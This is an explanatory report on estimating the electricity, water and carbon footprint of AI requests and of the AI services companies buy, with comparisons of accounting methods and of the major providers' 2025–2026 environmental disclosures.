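Li and colleagues estimated the electricity and water use of a request without measuring either. GPT-3's developers had stated in 2020 that the model used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages of text, or 4 Wh a page. Li and colleagues assumed the same 4 Wh for a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. To calculate water use, they applied the two-term formula with the PUE and WUE that Microsoft published for each of its data-centre locations and the World Resources Institute's off-site factors.

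At the US average, a 4 Wh request consumes 2.2 mL of water on site (4 × 0.55) and 14.7 mL at power stations (4 × 1.17 × 3.14). The total is 16.9 mL, or about 30 requests per bottle, and power stations account for 87% of it. Results for individual locations range from 10.5 requests per bottle in Washington to 70 in Ireland.

Later evidence supports Li and colleagues' water formula better than their energy figure. Their US average is 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, close to the 4.6 litres for Google's prompt when off-site water is included. Nearly all of the 17-fold gap between the two results comes from electricity use, which is 4 Wh in Li and colleagues' estimate and 0.22 Wh in Google's. Li and colleagues called their estimate conservative because a study of Nvidia's H100 servers implied about 10 Wh for a much smaller model. Later figures are lower, at 0.1 to 0.5 Wh for most short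 text requests since 2025.

At Google's energy use per prompt, a 500 mL bottle of water covers about 500 median prompts if both cooling and electricity generation are counted, or about 1,900 if only cooling is counted. At the UN University figure of 29 mL per prompt, it would cover 17. If that figure is water consumed at US-average rates, it implies about 7 Wh per prompt, far above current measurements of ordinary chat. If it is water withdrawn, it implies about 0.7 Wh.

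For one short email to consume a 500 mL bottle of water at Li and colleagues' US rates, the servers would have to use about 118 Wh, some 30 times what the study assumed. Even the highest estimate for a GPT-5 answer, 40 Wh, comes to about 150 mL. Long agentic tasks can consume much more. The coding agent that Luo and colleagues ran on a dedicated server used about 830 Wh per task, or 3.5 litres of water at the same rates. On a busy commercial server, the same task might need as little as 13 Wh and 55 mL.

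## How can a company calculate the footprint of the AI it buys?

A company calculates the footprint of the AI it buys by multiplying its use by an *emission factor*, the emissions per unit of activity, such as per euro spent or per million tokens. The method depends on whether the company has an invoice, a count of licences or messages, a count of tokens, or a finished figure from the supplier. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has methods for all of these cases and does not rank them strictly, so a company can weigh the quality of its data against the size of the purchase and the cost of a better estimate.

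Most companies need more than one method. In Trellis' *New suggested way to estimate AI emissions*, the carbon-accounting firm Watershed advises companies to start by listing their AI vendors and noting which sell a model directly and which build one into other software, then estimate each vendor's footprint with whatever data exist. The company should then ask its vendors for better data.

### From the money spent

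An invoice is enough for the spend-based method:

emissions = spend without VAT × inflation adjustment × emission factor per unit of currency

The emission factor comes from economic tables that divide the emissions of a whole industry, including its supply chain, by its sales. The inflation adjustment converts the spending into prices for the factor's year. Llopis-Garcia uses 0.1181 kg of CO2e per euro at 2019 prices, for computer services in Austria, and counts each euro spent in 2025 as 0.814 of a 2019 euro. Watershed's framework, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, uses 0.134 kg per 2023 dollar, for data processing and hosting in the United States. Yeardley uses 0.1177 kg per pound, which gives 1,177 kg for a company that spends £10,000 a year.

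These factors describe an average firm in a broad industry that includes web hosting and IT consulting. They also tie the calculated footprint to price, so if a provider halves its price, the footprint halves too, even though its servers use as much electricity as before. If the provider moves to a cleaner grid, the calculated footprint does not change.

Llopis-Garcia compared spend-based estimates with his own physical estimates for the same purchases at list prices, and the spend-based estimates were 1.7 to 12.3 times as high. The ratio was 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, compared with his small class of model on the world-average grid. It was 12.3 for the more expensive GPT-4o, compared with his mid-size class in the eastern United States. On Sweden's very clean grid, the two ratios rise to 10.7 and 46.7, because the physical estimates fall while the prices stay the same.

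That ratio does not measure the error in the spend-based figure, because the industry factor includes the supplier's offices, staff and other overheads, which the physical estimate leaves out. His physical estimate for mid-size models is also probably too low, which widens the gap. Spend-based figures are not a safe upper limit, because according to Watershed's framework they can understate emissions if providers sell below cost or run on carbon-intensive grids.

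A company can replace the industry average with its supplier's own emissions intensity. Yeardley did this using public reports and calculated emissions of 627 kg for £10,000 spent on Microsoft's Copilot and 513 kg for the same amount spent on Google's Gemini. Those intensities cover everything Microsoft and Google do, so they are still a poor guide to the emissions of one AI product.

The spend-based method remains the fallback for AI built into other software. The estimate then covers the whole subscription, and Llopis-Garcia advises against labelling it as AI unless the vendor prices the AI part separately.

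### From licences and messages

Many assistants for employees report messages or active users but no tokens. The company has to estimate the tokens, using typical values:

1. Take the number of messages from the product's administration page. If there is none, assume 30 a month for each active user, or 24 for each licence.
2. Multiply by the tokens in a typical exchange, which Llopis-Garcia puts at 928 input and 282 output tokens.
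3. Multiply the output tokens alone by 2.195 to allow for hidden reasoning, on the assumption of 25 times the output in about 5% of messages.
4. Look up the vendor's default model, assign it to a size class, and apply the token formula below.

With these defaults and the world-average grid, one message causes about 0.08 g of CO2e on a mid-size model and 0.32 g on a frontier one. An employee who sends 30 messages a month would cause between 30 and 114 g a year.

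The number of messages is the weakest input. The default of 30 per user per month comes from British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which counted actions in office software, and people may use a chat assistant far more. OpenAI's threshold for a heavy user of ChatGPT Enterprise is equivalent to 325 messages a month, almost 11 times the default. If the product reports its own message count, the company should use that instead.

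Using the typical exchange also underestimates a company's total, because its token counts are medians and the total depends on the mean, which is higher. Llopis-Garcia kept the medians because his input and output figures come from different collections of conversations, so the means would not describe a measured exchange either.

Watershed's framework gives no values per message or per licence, and it directs customers who have only those counts to the spend-based method. It also says that reconstructing token counts may not be worth the effort when a vendor charges a flat fee. That is reasonable for a small contract, although the spend-based result will probably be several times too high.

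### From tokens

A company that uses a programming interface has a record of its tokens. Because input, cached and output tokens need different amounts of energy, Llopis-Garcia converts them all into *effective tokens*, the number of output tokens that would use the same energy in the benchmark behind his factors:

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × uncached input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

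As in his estimate for a single request, the divisor avoids counting the benchmark's own input twice. Emissions then follow from two factors:

emissions = effective tokens × serving factor + billed tokens × training factor

The serving factor covers electricity, servers and buildings. The training factor applies to all billed tokens, because it divides the footprint of the final training runs among all the tokens sold for that model.

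| Model class | Serving, world average | Serving, EU average | Serving, eastern US | Serving, Sweden | Training, everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0361 | 0.0183 | 0.0232 | 0.0041 | 0.0006 |
| Mid-size | 0.1187 | 0.0605 | 0.0765 | 0.0139 | 0.0029 |
| Frontier | 0.4425 | 0.2256 | 0.2851 | 0.0522 | 0.0128 |

All values are in kilograms of CO2e per million tokens, counting effective tokens for serving and billed tokens for training. One request from a coding agent has about 85,000 billed tokens, most of them cached, but only about 4,900 effective ones. Applying the serving factor to billed tokens by mistake would make the total for such work about 12 times too high. A company that knows only its billed total can multiply it by 0.302 to estimate its effective tokens. This assumes that 85% of the billed tokens are uncached input.

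The company also needs a size class and a region. If the provider does not publish a model's size, Llopis-Garcia infers the class from the product range. Models with names such as "mini", "flash" and "haiku" are classed as small, the standard model as mid-size, and the top model as frontier. Llopis-Garcia treats an unrecognised model as frontier and uses the world average for an unknown region.

This method's main weakness is that it ignores how busy the machines were. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) reports that a lightly loaded chip used 28 to 32 times more energy per output token than a saturated one. Luo and colleagues measured a similar spread. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) notes that published benchmarks often describe well-used, highly optimised machines, while companies' own deployments may stand idle for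 long periods. A large provider probably keeps its machines fairly busy, so the full 30-fold range is unlikely to apply to its service. A company that rents or runs its own accelerators should not use factors that assume a full load.

Energy figures from tests on nearly idle machines cause the opposite error, an overestimate. The Watershed white paper describes a hypothetical financial firm that buys 17.6 billion tokens a year for about $100,000. In *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, Bistline estimates that the firm's tokens would cause 54 tonnes of CO2e if they used as much energy as in standard tests that process one request at a time. Watershed's token factors give 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes.

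### From a supplier's own figure

A supplier that knows the energy and the location of each customer's requests could provide the best figure of all:

emissions = tokens × the supplier's emissions per token

If the supplier gives only kilowatt-hours per token, the customer can multiply that figure by the carbon intensity of electricity in the region where the model runs to get emissions per token. The customer can then add emissions from hardware and training, using other sources. The customer should check whether the supplier's figure covers the whole life cycle up to delivery and whether an independent party has verified it.

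Llopis-Garcia found no major provider that offers customers such a figure for their own use of a particular model or service, so this method is still mostly theoretical. Watershed's framework illustrates the method with Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt, which isn't specific to the customer's model or region. For the invented firm, that figure gives 4.5 tonnes with location-based electricity and 3.2 tonnes with market-based.

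Those results and the token method's 5.4 and 3.7 tonnes share a source, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Splitting the firm's 17.6 billion tokens into 500-token prompts at Google's 0.24 Wh each gives 8,448 kWh. Watershed's token factors give the same figure before overheads, because Watershed derived them from the same prompt and the same assumed length. Most of the remaining difference comes from the PUE of 1.45 that the example applies to the token method. All four totals also include the same assumed 1.8 tonnes for training, which is 56% of the lowest total.

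Buyers can at least ask suppliers for the missing numbers. The Watershed paper prioritises the model family, the energy used per 1,000 tokens, the emissions per million tokens calculated with both electricity methods, and the serving region. The business network BSR advises buyers to also ask how the supplier allocates emissions to customers, what it excludes, and how it cools its data centres.

### Who offers the methods

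Four organisations published token-based methods in 2026, and three of them appeared within about two months. A fifth option, EcoLogits, is a tool for developers. Their commercial interests matter because most of these methods support a product:

| Method | Commercial interest | Treatment of closed models | What a buyer can use directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watershed | Sells carbon-management software | Default values for large cloud operators and for unknown providers | Factors per token and per dollar |
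| Greenpixie | Sells comparisons of AI models' emissions | Sorts them into size groups and simulates many possible sizes | No energy values per token |
| Sustainable AI Group | Competes with SOMA AI, according to Llopis-Garcia | Matches each to five measured open models | Figures per session for six sample tasks |
| Llopis-Garcia | Founded SOMA AI, which sells reporting software built on his method | Three size classes | Factors by class and region, and defaults for messages |
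| EcoLogits | Free, open-source code | Estimates the number of parameters | Software that estimates each request |

Watershed's customers include Walmart and Dollar Tree, according to Trellis. Its head of science, John Bistline, developed the framework with colleagues and academics from Stanford and Tsinghua universities, and consulted two customers, the payments company Block and the software company Okta. Greenpixie, a British start-up, has customers including Mastercard and Unilever, according to Trellis (2026). These firms benefit when companies decide to report AI's footprint separately, whether that footprint is high or low.

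Horswill and colleagues at Greenpixie measured open models on two generations of Nvidia chips and fitted a statistical model that predicts energy per token from a model's size, its traffic and how it is run. Their method also covers hardware, training and water. They do not print the resulting energy values, so a buyer cannot repeat the calculation without Greenpixie's service. The Sustainable AI Group's data are licensed for non-commercial use.

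EcoLogits takes its energy values from the same ML.ENERGY benchmark as Llopis-Garcia, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is accurate. EcoLogits has to run inside the application that sends the requests, so it works for a software team but not for an accountant with a quarterly bill.

Much of this information comes from a comparison by Llopis-Garcia. His own method scores well in it because, as he concedes, the criteria are the requirements he designed that method to meet. Still, his method has the clearest advantage for a buyer who starts with a bill, since he publishes factors for each class and region, the rules for assigning models, and the code.

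### One workload, two methods

Suppose a company sends 10 million uncached input tokens to a model in a month and receives 1 million output tokens. Watershed's defaults for a large cloud operator are 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, with a PUE of 1.10:

- Input: 10,000 × 0.32 = 3,200 Wh
- Output: 1,000 × 0.96 = 960 Wh
- With cooling and power distribution: 4,160 × 1.10 = 4,576 Wh, or about 4.6 kWh

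Llopis-Garcia's formula gives (1 million + 0.30 × 10 million) ÷ 1.339, or 2.99 million effective tokens. At 0.2357 kWh per million, the rate for his mid-size class, they use 0.70 kWh. At 0.8777 kWh per million, the rate for his frontier class, they use 2.62 kWh.

To compare emissions, both methods need the same grid. The table uses Llopis-Garcia's world average of 483 g per kilowatt-hour.

| | Watershed defaults | Llopis-Garcia, mid-size | Llopis-Garcia, frontier |
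|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, kWh | 4.58 | 0.70 | 2.62 |
| Emissions from electricity, kg CO2e | 2.21 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Servers and buildings, kg | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Total before training, kg | 2.40 | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| Training, kg | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Total with training, kg | 3.50 | 0.39 | 1.46 |

Excluding training, Watershed's result is 6.8 times the mid-size figure and 1.8 times the frontier one. Watershed designed its framework mainly for frontier models, so the frontier ratio compares the methods more fairly. But a buyer could easily face the larger gap, because Watershed's hypothetical firm uses a model priced about like Claude Sonnet, which Llopis-Garcia's rules class as mid-size.

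The 6.5-fold electricity gap in the mid-size comparison has two about equally important causes. One is that Watershed derived its defaults from Google's median prompt by assuming a length of 500 tokens and counting some overheads twice. If that prompt was as long as Llopis-Garcia's typical exchange, 1,210 tokens, the defaults give 2.6 times the energy that Google measured.

The other cause is that Llopis-Garcia chose the most efficient server settings, which helps explain why his estimate for the mid-size class is 2.4 times lower than Google's figure for the same exchange. Google's figure would therefore be roughly midway, in proportional terms, between the two methods' estimates.

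Watershed reports training on a separate line, so two companies' published totals could also differ by almost half just because one left that line out.

Caching widens the gap again. If 9 million of the 10 million input tokens came from the cache, the mid-size estimate would fall from 0.70 to 0.31 kWh. Watershed's defaults have no rate for cached tokens and would stay at 4.58 kWh, almost 15 times as much. But the framework allows a lower rate for cached tokens if the provider publishes one.

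The spend-based method gives a higher figure for the same workload than any of these. At the prices in Watershed's example, $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the company would pay $40. Applying Watershed's factor to that amount gives 5.4 kg, before any inflation adjustment.

If a company uses only one of Llopis-Garcia's two values for a closed model whose size is unpublished, the frontier-class value is more defensible because it agrees better with the published figures for ordinary chat. A company that chooses the mid-size value because of the model's price should show the frontier-class value beside it.

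### A 200-person firm

Llopis-Garcia applies his method to a hypothetical European professional-services firm with 200 employees, for 2025. The firm buys AI in three ways, and each needs a different calculation.

The firm sends 90 million input tokens to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and receives 30 million output tokens, for about €465. OpenAI does not disclose the region where it processes them, so the calculation uses the world-average grid. It places GPT-4o in the mid-size class based on its price. The 120 million billed tokens become 42.6 million effective ones. Serving them causes 5.1 kg of CO2e and training adds 0.35 kg, for a total of 5.4 kg. The spend-based method would give 44.7 kg for the same purchase.

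Fifty employees also have ChatGPT Enterprise and send 18,000 messages in the year. The default model changed in August from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which Llopis-Garcia counts as frontier. He therefore weights the two model classes by the number of days each was the default. With his values for tokens per message and reasoning, the messages come to 3.1 kg.

The two services together cause 8.5 kg of emissions a year. The third is an €8,000 subscription to the office software Notion, which includes AI features. The vendor sells the AI only as part of the package, so only the spend-based method applies, and it gives 769 kg for the whole subscription. This is about 90 times the total for the other two services, though it is based on the least informative record of the three. Llopis-Garcia does not add it to the 8.5 kg because the subscription pays for much more than AI.

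The quantities are invented, so the example shows how the calculation works, not how much a real firm uses. Thirty messages a month is a modest assumption. If each of the fifty employees sent 325, the total would be 39.4 kg.

### Fifty developers with coding agents

The second example is a team of fifty software developers who use a coding agent every day. Llopis-Garcia had no usage export from such a team, so he estimated its token use from cost. According to Anthropic's documentation, companies pay about $150 to $250 a month for each developer who uses Claude Code. At the list prices of a mid-priced model, with most of the input cached, that buys 270 to 451 million tokens. He uses the midpoint of 361 million tokens per developer per month, or 216 billion a year for the team.

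He assumes that each request contains 85,000 tokens, 400 of them output, and that 91% of the input comes from the cache. These assumptions reduce the 216 billion billed tokens to 12.4 billion effective ones. On the world-average grid, he estimates emissions of 2.1 tonnes of CO2e a year for a mid-size model and 8.3 tonnes for a frontier one.

He notes that his 8.3-tonne estimate is inconsistent, because he derived the number of tokens from the price of a mid-priced model but applied the energy use of a frontier model. At frontier prices, the same budget buys only about 60% as many tokens, which gives 5.0 tonnes. The higher figure is right only for a team that sends 216 billion tokens a year to a frontier model.

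Training makes up about 30% of the mid-size total, compared with 8% in the monthly workload above. Cached tokens take little energy to serve, but this calculation assigns them a full share of training, so they account for much of the training figure. A provider that spread training over effective tokens would get a different figure.

The weights for cached and uncached input and the number of tokens per developer are also assumptions, and changing them could move the result further. Varying the weights within Llopis-Garcia's range gives 1.4 to 3.0 tonnes for the mid-size class, and the much higher estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues for re-read text suggests that even this range may be too narrow. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, implies about one-seventeenth as many tokens per developer as the example assumes. The example therefore describes a team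 of heavy users, but the OpenRouter figure probably understates an active team's use because many of the service's registered developers are probably inactive.

A real team that pays by use could avoid most of the guesswork about volume by reading its token counts from the vendor's export.

### Stating the uncertainty

BSR advises companies that answer customers' questions about AI emissions to say what they measured, what they estimated and what they left out, and to avoid false precision. Llopis-Garcia's example shows why one error margin cannot do this. His 8.5 kg for the 200-person firm changes as follows:

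| What changes | Result, kg CO2e |
|---|---|
| Nothing (central estimate) | 8.5 |
| Overheads, hardware and token weights vary within their ranges | 7.0–11.1 |
| Tokens per message are lower or higher | 7.0–12.6 |
| Server, idle and building overheads are all high | 13.6 |
| The servers are in Sweden, or in Singapore | 1.5 or 8.8 |
| Every model is one size class smaller, or larger | 2.5 or 26.1 |
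| Servers run at average instead of best efficiency | about 23 |
| All model development replaces the final training runs | 12.7–25.5 |

The range of 7.0 to 11.1 kg comes from 20,000 simulated combinations of the inputs and looks the most scientific. It is also one of the least useful to a reader, because it leaves out the region, the model's size and the efficiency of the servers, which matter more. Llopis-Garcia reports these kinds of uncertainty separately. He is right not to merge them, since the last row measures something different from the others and a single range would hide that. Eight rows are too many for most company reports, however. A note of this kind would cover the main points for the 200-person firm:

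> The AI services we bought caused an estimated 8.5 kg CO2e in 2025 (Scope 3, Category 1). We calculated this from 120 million billed tokens and 18,000 messages, using published average emission factors and no supplier emissions data. Our suppliers do not disclose the size or location of their models, so we inferred size from price and used the world-average carbon intensity of electricity. The figure would be about 26 kg if the models were one size class larger, and about 23 kg if the servers ran at average efficiency. The estimate includes final training runs but no other model development. We count one software subscription with AI features in our spend-based total instead.

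The company should also keep the usage exports, the list of models with their assigned classes, and the version of the factors it used, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. It has to remove the AI suppliers' invoices from its general spend-based total, or it will count the same purchase twice.

A change of method can make a footprint appear to rise or fall between years. If the 200-person firm had used the spend-based method for its programming interface in 2024 and switched to tokens in 2025, that line would have fallen from about 45 to 5 kg with no change in use. The firm would have to recalculate the 2024 figure by the new method or say that the method caused the fall. The same applies when a vendor reveals a model's size and the model moves to another class. The token method can show a real saving when a firm switches from a vendor's standard model to its smaller one, but the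 size of that saving is only as reliable as the class averages.

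## What do AI and cloud providers disclose?

Providers publish a lot of company-wide environmental data but very little about the individual models they sell. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta issue annual environmental reports, and the three that sell cloud computing also give customers a carbon dashboard. As of October 2026, no dashboard broke its figures down by AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their emissions by August 2026.

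### The annual reports side by side

Google, Microsoft and Amazon released their latest reports within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. The table covers only these three because Meta reports later in the year. In July, Axios expected Meta's 2026 report in late summer or early autumn.

| | Google, 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TWh | 43.6 | 37.0 | not published |
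| Scope 2, location-based, million tonnes CO2e | 15.15 | 12.03 | 21.82 |
| Scope 2, market-based, million tonnes CO2e | 2.82 | 2.71 | 3.74 |
| Scope 3, million tonnes CO2e | 15.95 | 18.24 | 61.74 |
| PUE | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Water withdrawn, billion litres | 55.6 | 13.3 | 9.4 (data centres only) |
| Water used by power stations | not published | not published | not published |
| Total for AI | none | none | none |

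Most of Microsoft's figures come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), but its PUE comes from Oladimeji's *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion* (2026). Google's emissions and water figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its parent company, Alphabet, and its electricity use comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Auditors gave all three companies "limited assurance", which means they found no sign of a material error but checked much less than they would in a full audit.

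The emissions table in Amazon's sustainability report gives only one figure for purchased electricity, 3.74 million tonnes. The location-based figure, almost six times as high, is in a footnote to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Amazon.

Amazon's totals are also the least informative about computing, because they include warehouses, shops and a delivery fleet. Amazon publishes no electricity figure, so outsiders have to estimate it, and two reasonable estimates disagree. If Amazon's grids emit as much per kilowatt-hour as Google's and Microsoft's (325 to 347 g), its 21.82 million tonnes of emissions from electricity imply that the whole company uses 63 to 67 TWh. But Amazon's data centres withdrew 9.4 billion litres of water at a reported 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity, which implies 78 TWh for computing and about 89 TWh with cooling and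 power distribution. The data centres can't use more than the whole company, so either Amazon's grids are cleaner than its rivals' or its two water figures cover different sets of buildings. On either estimate, Amazon uses far more electricity than Google.

The companies also present their efficiency in ways that are hard to compare. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google's data centres use 83% less "overhead" energy than the industry average. Amazon describes its PUE of 1.14 as 30% better than the 1.63 of on-premises data centres. Google compares only the part of PUE above 1, while Amazon compares the whole ratio. Calculated Google's way, Amazon's advantage would be 78%.

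### 100% renewable, with millions of tonnes left over

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all state that they matched 100% of their electricity with renewable energy, yet each has 2.7 to 3.7 million tonnes of market-based emissions, because the two figures follow different rules. The companies calculate the percentage globally over a full year and count the wind, solar and hydropower already in local grids. Market-based emissions depend on what a company has bought in each market, so a contract for American wind power probably does little to lower those of a data centre in Asia.

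Microsoft publishes both its emissions and its electricity by region, so an outsider can calculate the intensity of each:

| Microsoft's electricity, year to June 2025 | Location-based, g CO2e per kWh | Market-based, g CO2e per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 300 | 0.06 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 254 | 63 |
| Latin America | 122 | 51 |
| Asia | 572 | 373 |
| World | 325 | 73 |

A customer whose requests run in Asia should therefore not use Microsoft's world average. Google's pattern is similar, with the Asia-Pacific region accounting for 15% of its location-based Scope 2 emissions and 67% of its market-based ones.

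Microsoft's world average of 73 g per kWh is about eight times the 9 g its figures implied a year earlier. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying short-term renewable certificates separately from power, and it now puts the money into long-term contracts that help build new plants. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions rose tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based ones rose 21%. By the market-based method, a request that uses 0.24 Wh at Microsoft now causes 0.018 g of emissions instead of 0.002 g, though the servers need no more electricity.

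Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes the 25% rise in the company's total emissions mainly to new data centres and the end of these certificates. Market-based Scope 2 accounts for about 60% of the rise. Microsoft looks worse, but its market-based figure now better reflects what its purchases achieve.

Google's location-based Scope 2 emissions rose by about a third, from 11.28 million tonnes in 2024. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that combined Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 2%, while electricity use grew by 37%. By contrast, Axios covered the same Google report under the headline *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

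Sources also differ on Google's Scope 3 emissions. New Project Media reports 11.6 million tonnes, while Ernst & Young reviewed a figure of 15.95 million. The lower number is probably a narrower count that Google uses for its climate target. Google also seems to have used the narrower count when it said, as Trellis reports, that its footprint would have been five times larger without its clean-energy contracts and efficiency work. Google puts the avoided emissions at 58 million tonnes. Adding them to its narrower total emissions of 14.5 million tonnes gives exactly five times that total, while adding them to the full 18.8 million gives about four times.

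### Water and individual sites

Google withdraws about 1.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, and Microsoft about 0.36. Amazon reports 0.12, but that is per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity in its data centres, a somewhat different measure. Amazon also says its data centres are seven times more water-efficient than the industry average. Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) notes that no operators report such an average. Amazon derived it from an academic study published in January, using a US Energy Department conversion method.

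Site-level data matter more than averages for water. Microsoft's latest report has a new table of electricity and water use at 29 locations. Its data centres in Phoenix withdrew 981 million litres, about one litre per kilowatt-hour. Its Dublin data centres used more electricity but withdrew only 18 million litres, about one seventy-fifth as much water per kilowatt-hour. The table also lists non-potable water separately, which made up 99% of the supply in Singapore.

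The table covers only data centres that Microsoft owns. S&P Global (2026) calculates that these account for about 43% of the company's electricity use, and Microsoft is leasing more and more capacity from other firms. The listed sites account for about 36% of its water withdrawals. The auditor, Deloitte, reviewed part of the fact sheet but not this table.

According to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*, only Google and Meta publish water withdrawals for every municipality where they operate. Even these two publish the figures only once a data centre is running, which is too late for residents who want to know how much water a planned site will need.

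### De Vries-Gao's ranking

Alex de Vries-Gao, the researcher behind Digiconomist, reviewed the companies' latest disclosures for Axios and ranked them on transparency alone:

1. Meta
2. Google and Microsoft, in what he called a "toss-up"
3. Amazon

De Vries-Gao ranks the companies by how much they disclose, regardless of how good their figures are. Meta is the only one of the four that publishes the water used to generate its electricity. Amazon has the best water-efficiency figure but ranks last because it provides the fewest metrics and omits its electricity use. He called Microsoft's new site table "a significant improvement in transparency". Google ranks lower because it publishes no companywide WUE. He estimated one from Google's own data, and Google would rank last on that measure, which is consistent with the withdrawal figures above. Axios gives his reasons but no scoring system,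 so it is unclear how close the four companies are.

Amazon deserves last place because it doesn't disclose its electricity use, the starting point for almost every other calculation. For a company that buys AI, though, the ranking matters less than a gap that all four providers share.

### No separate line for AI

Eric Masanet told Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) that AI has no line of its own in "most or any" of the technology industry's sustainability reports. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI as customers that run demanding AI work in its data centres, but their share of its 21.82 million tonnes of emissions is unknown.

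Emissions from *capital goods*, which include servers and new buildings, are an indirect sign of the AI build-out. They rose by 44% at Microsoft, to 9.0 million tonnes, and by 43% at Amazon, to 17.0 million. Alphabet combines them with emissions from the use of its products, citing "business confidentiality", but states that emissions from product use are not material. Nearly all of the combined 9.0 million tonnes must therefore come from capital goods.

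These hardware figures vary in quality. Microsoft used suppliers' data to calculate 78% of its capital-goods emissions and Alphabet about 7%, although the two companies may define supplier data differently. Alphabet calculates most of its server emissions with life-cycle models of the main components.

The companies' disclosures about AI itself are hard to use. Amazon reports that its Trainium3 chip produces over five times as many output tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, but gives no absolute number, so a buyer can't calculate the energy per token. Google's per-prompt study gives an absolute number, which Google still cites, but it dates from May 2025. Google notes that the figure will change as it adds models and has not been independently verified.

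### What a cloud customer can see

A company that uses AI through a cloud provider can log in and see its own share of the provider's emissions. Llopis-Garcia compared the tools as of October 2026. All of them cover Scopes 1, 2 and 3, but they differ in detail:

| Tool | Finest level of detail | How AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Sustainability | Account and Region, with three named services | Under "Other" |
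| Google Cloud Carbon Footprint | Individual product | Vertex AI and the Gemini API on separate lines |
| Azure Emissions Impact Dashboard | Subscription | Not separate |
| Azure Carbon Optimization | Individual resource | By resource, not by model |

Amazon says the tool for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives detailed data by service, but according to Llopis-Garcia the console lists only EC2 (rented computers), S3 (storage) and CloudFront (content delivery) by name. Use of a language model through AWS appears under "Other", together with databases and all other services.

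Google's tool is the most useful for AI. It reports emissions for Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications, and for the Gemini API, which gives software direct access to Gemini models. A company that uses a single model through the Gemini API could divide the emissions reported for the API by its token count to get a rough emission factor. If it uses several models, the result would be an average for its mix. How closely either figure reflects the energy actually used depends on how Google divides emissions among its products and customers.

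Microsoft will retire the Emissions Impact Dashboard on 31 March 2027 and replace it with Azure Carbon Optimization. Companies that want a continuous record should export their old data before then. A *resource* in Azure is one service that the customer has set up, such as a database or an AI endpoint. A company that gave each model its own resource might be able to compare the models' emissions.

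AWS added water withdrawal estimates to its customer reporting in July 2026. TechInformed's *AWS gives cloud customers annual water withdrawal estimates* reports that customers can see their estimated share, in cubic metres, by account, service and Region, at no extra charge. AWS's *Water withdrawals* explains that the tool divides the water its data centres withdraw among customers according to their use of each service. The total includes cooling water, domestic water used inside the buildings and water for fire tanks, from any source, including rain and reclaimed wastewater.

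The AWS water figures have three limits:

- They measure withdrawal, not consumption, and leave out the power stations.
- They arrive once a year. AWS publishes each year's data by the following July, so a company may wait 18 months to learn about its use in January.
- The outside check was narrow. Apex's *Independent Assurance Statement* covers the method for dividing the water among customers, but not the total that AWS divides.

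None of this helps a company that buys ChatGPT or Claude directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the cloud provider's customer is then the model company. The model company can presumably see a dashboard figure for its own cloud use, but its customers cannot.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and other model companies

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*, found that neither had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, pledged to reach net zero or published a sustainability report. The only climate step they noted by either company was Anthropic joining Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. They found that the emissions of SpaceXAI's models were also unknown. Mistral remains the only specialist model company to have published measured results for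 its assistant, which it did in its life-cycle study.

A new California rule required companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions by a deadline in the second week of November 2026. Marketplace reported on 16 November that there had been no carbon report from OpenAI or Anthropic "until now", but did not mention one from either company since the deadline.

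Such a report would probably disappoint a buyer anyway. Emissions from the electricity used for rented computing fall under Scope 3, which this year's filings don't cover, so a model company could report small Scope 1 and 2 emissions while its models use large amounts of electricity in other firms' data centres. The figures will be more informative for any data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic control. Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled against the part of the law that would have required supply-chain (Scope 3) figures from next year.

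### Why providers hold back

Competition is the most common explanation for companies' reluctance to share data. Boris Gamazaychikov of the Sustainable AI Group told Axios that companies are reluctant because they compete with each other and are publicly traded. The concern about competition is plausible for energy per token, which would give rivals a clue to a provider's costs, but much weaker for yearly electricity totals, which Google and Microsoft already publish.

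Google says it publishes no companywide WUE because a global average hides how it adapts cooling to the water risk at each site. That is a fair criticism of averages, but it doesn't justify leaving one out, because a company can publish an average alongside the site figures. Google also used its own average WUE in its per-prompt study.

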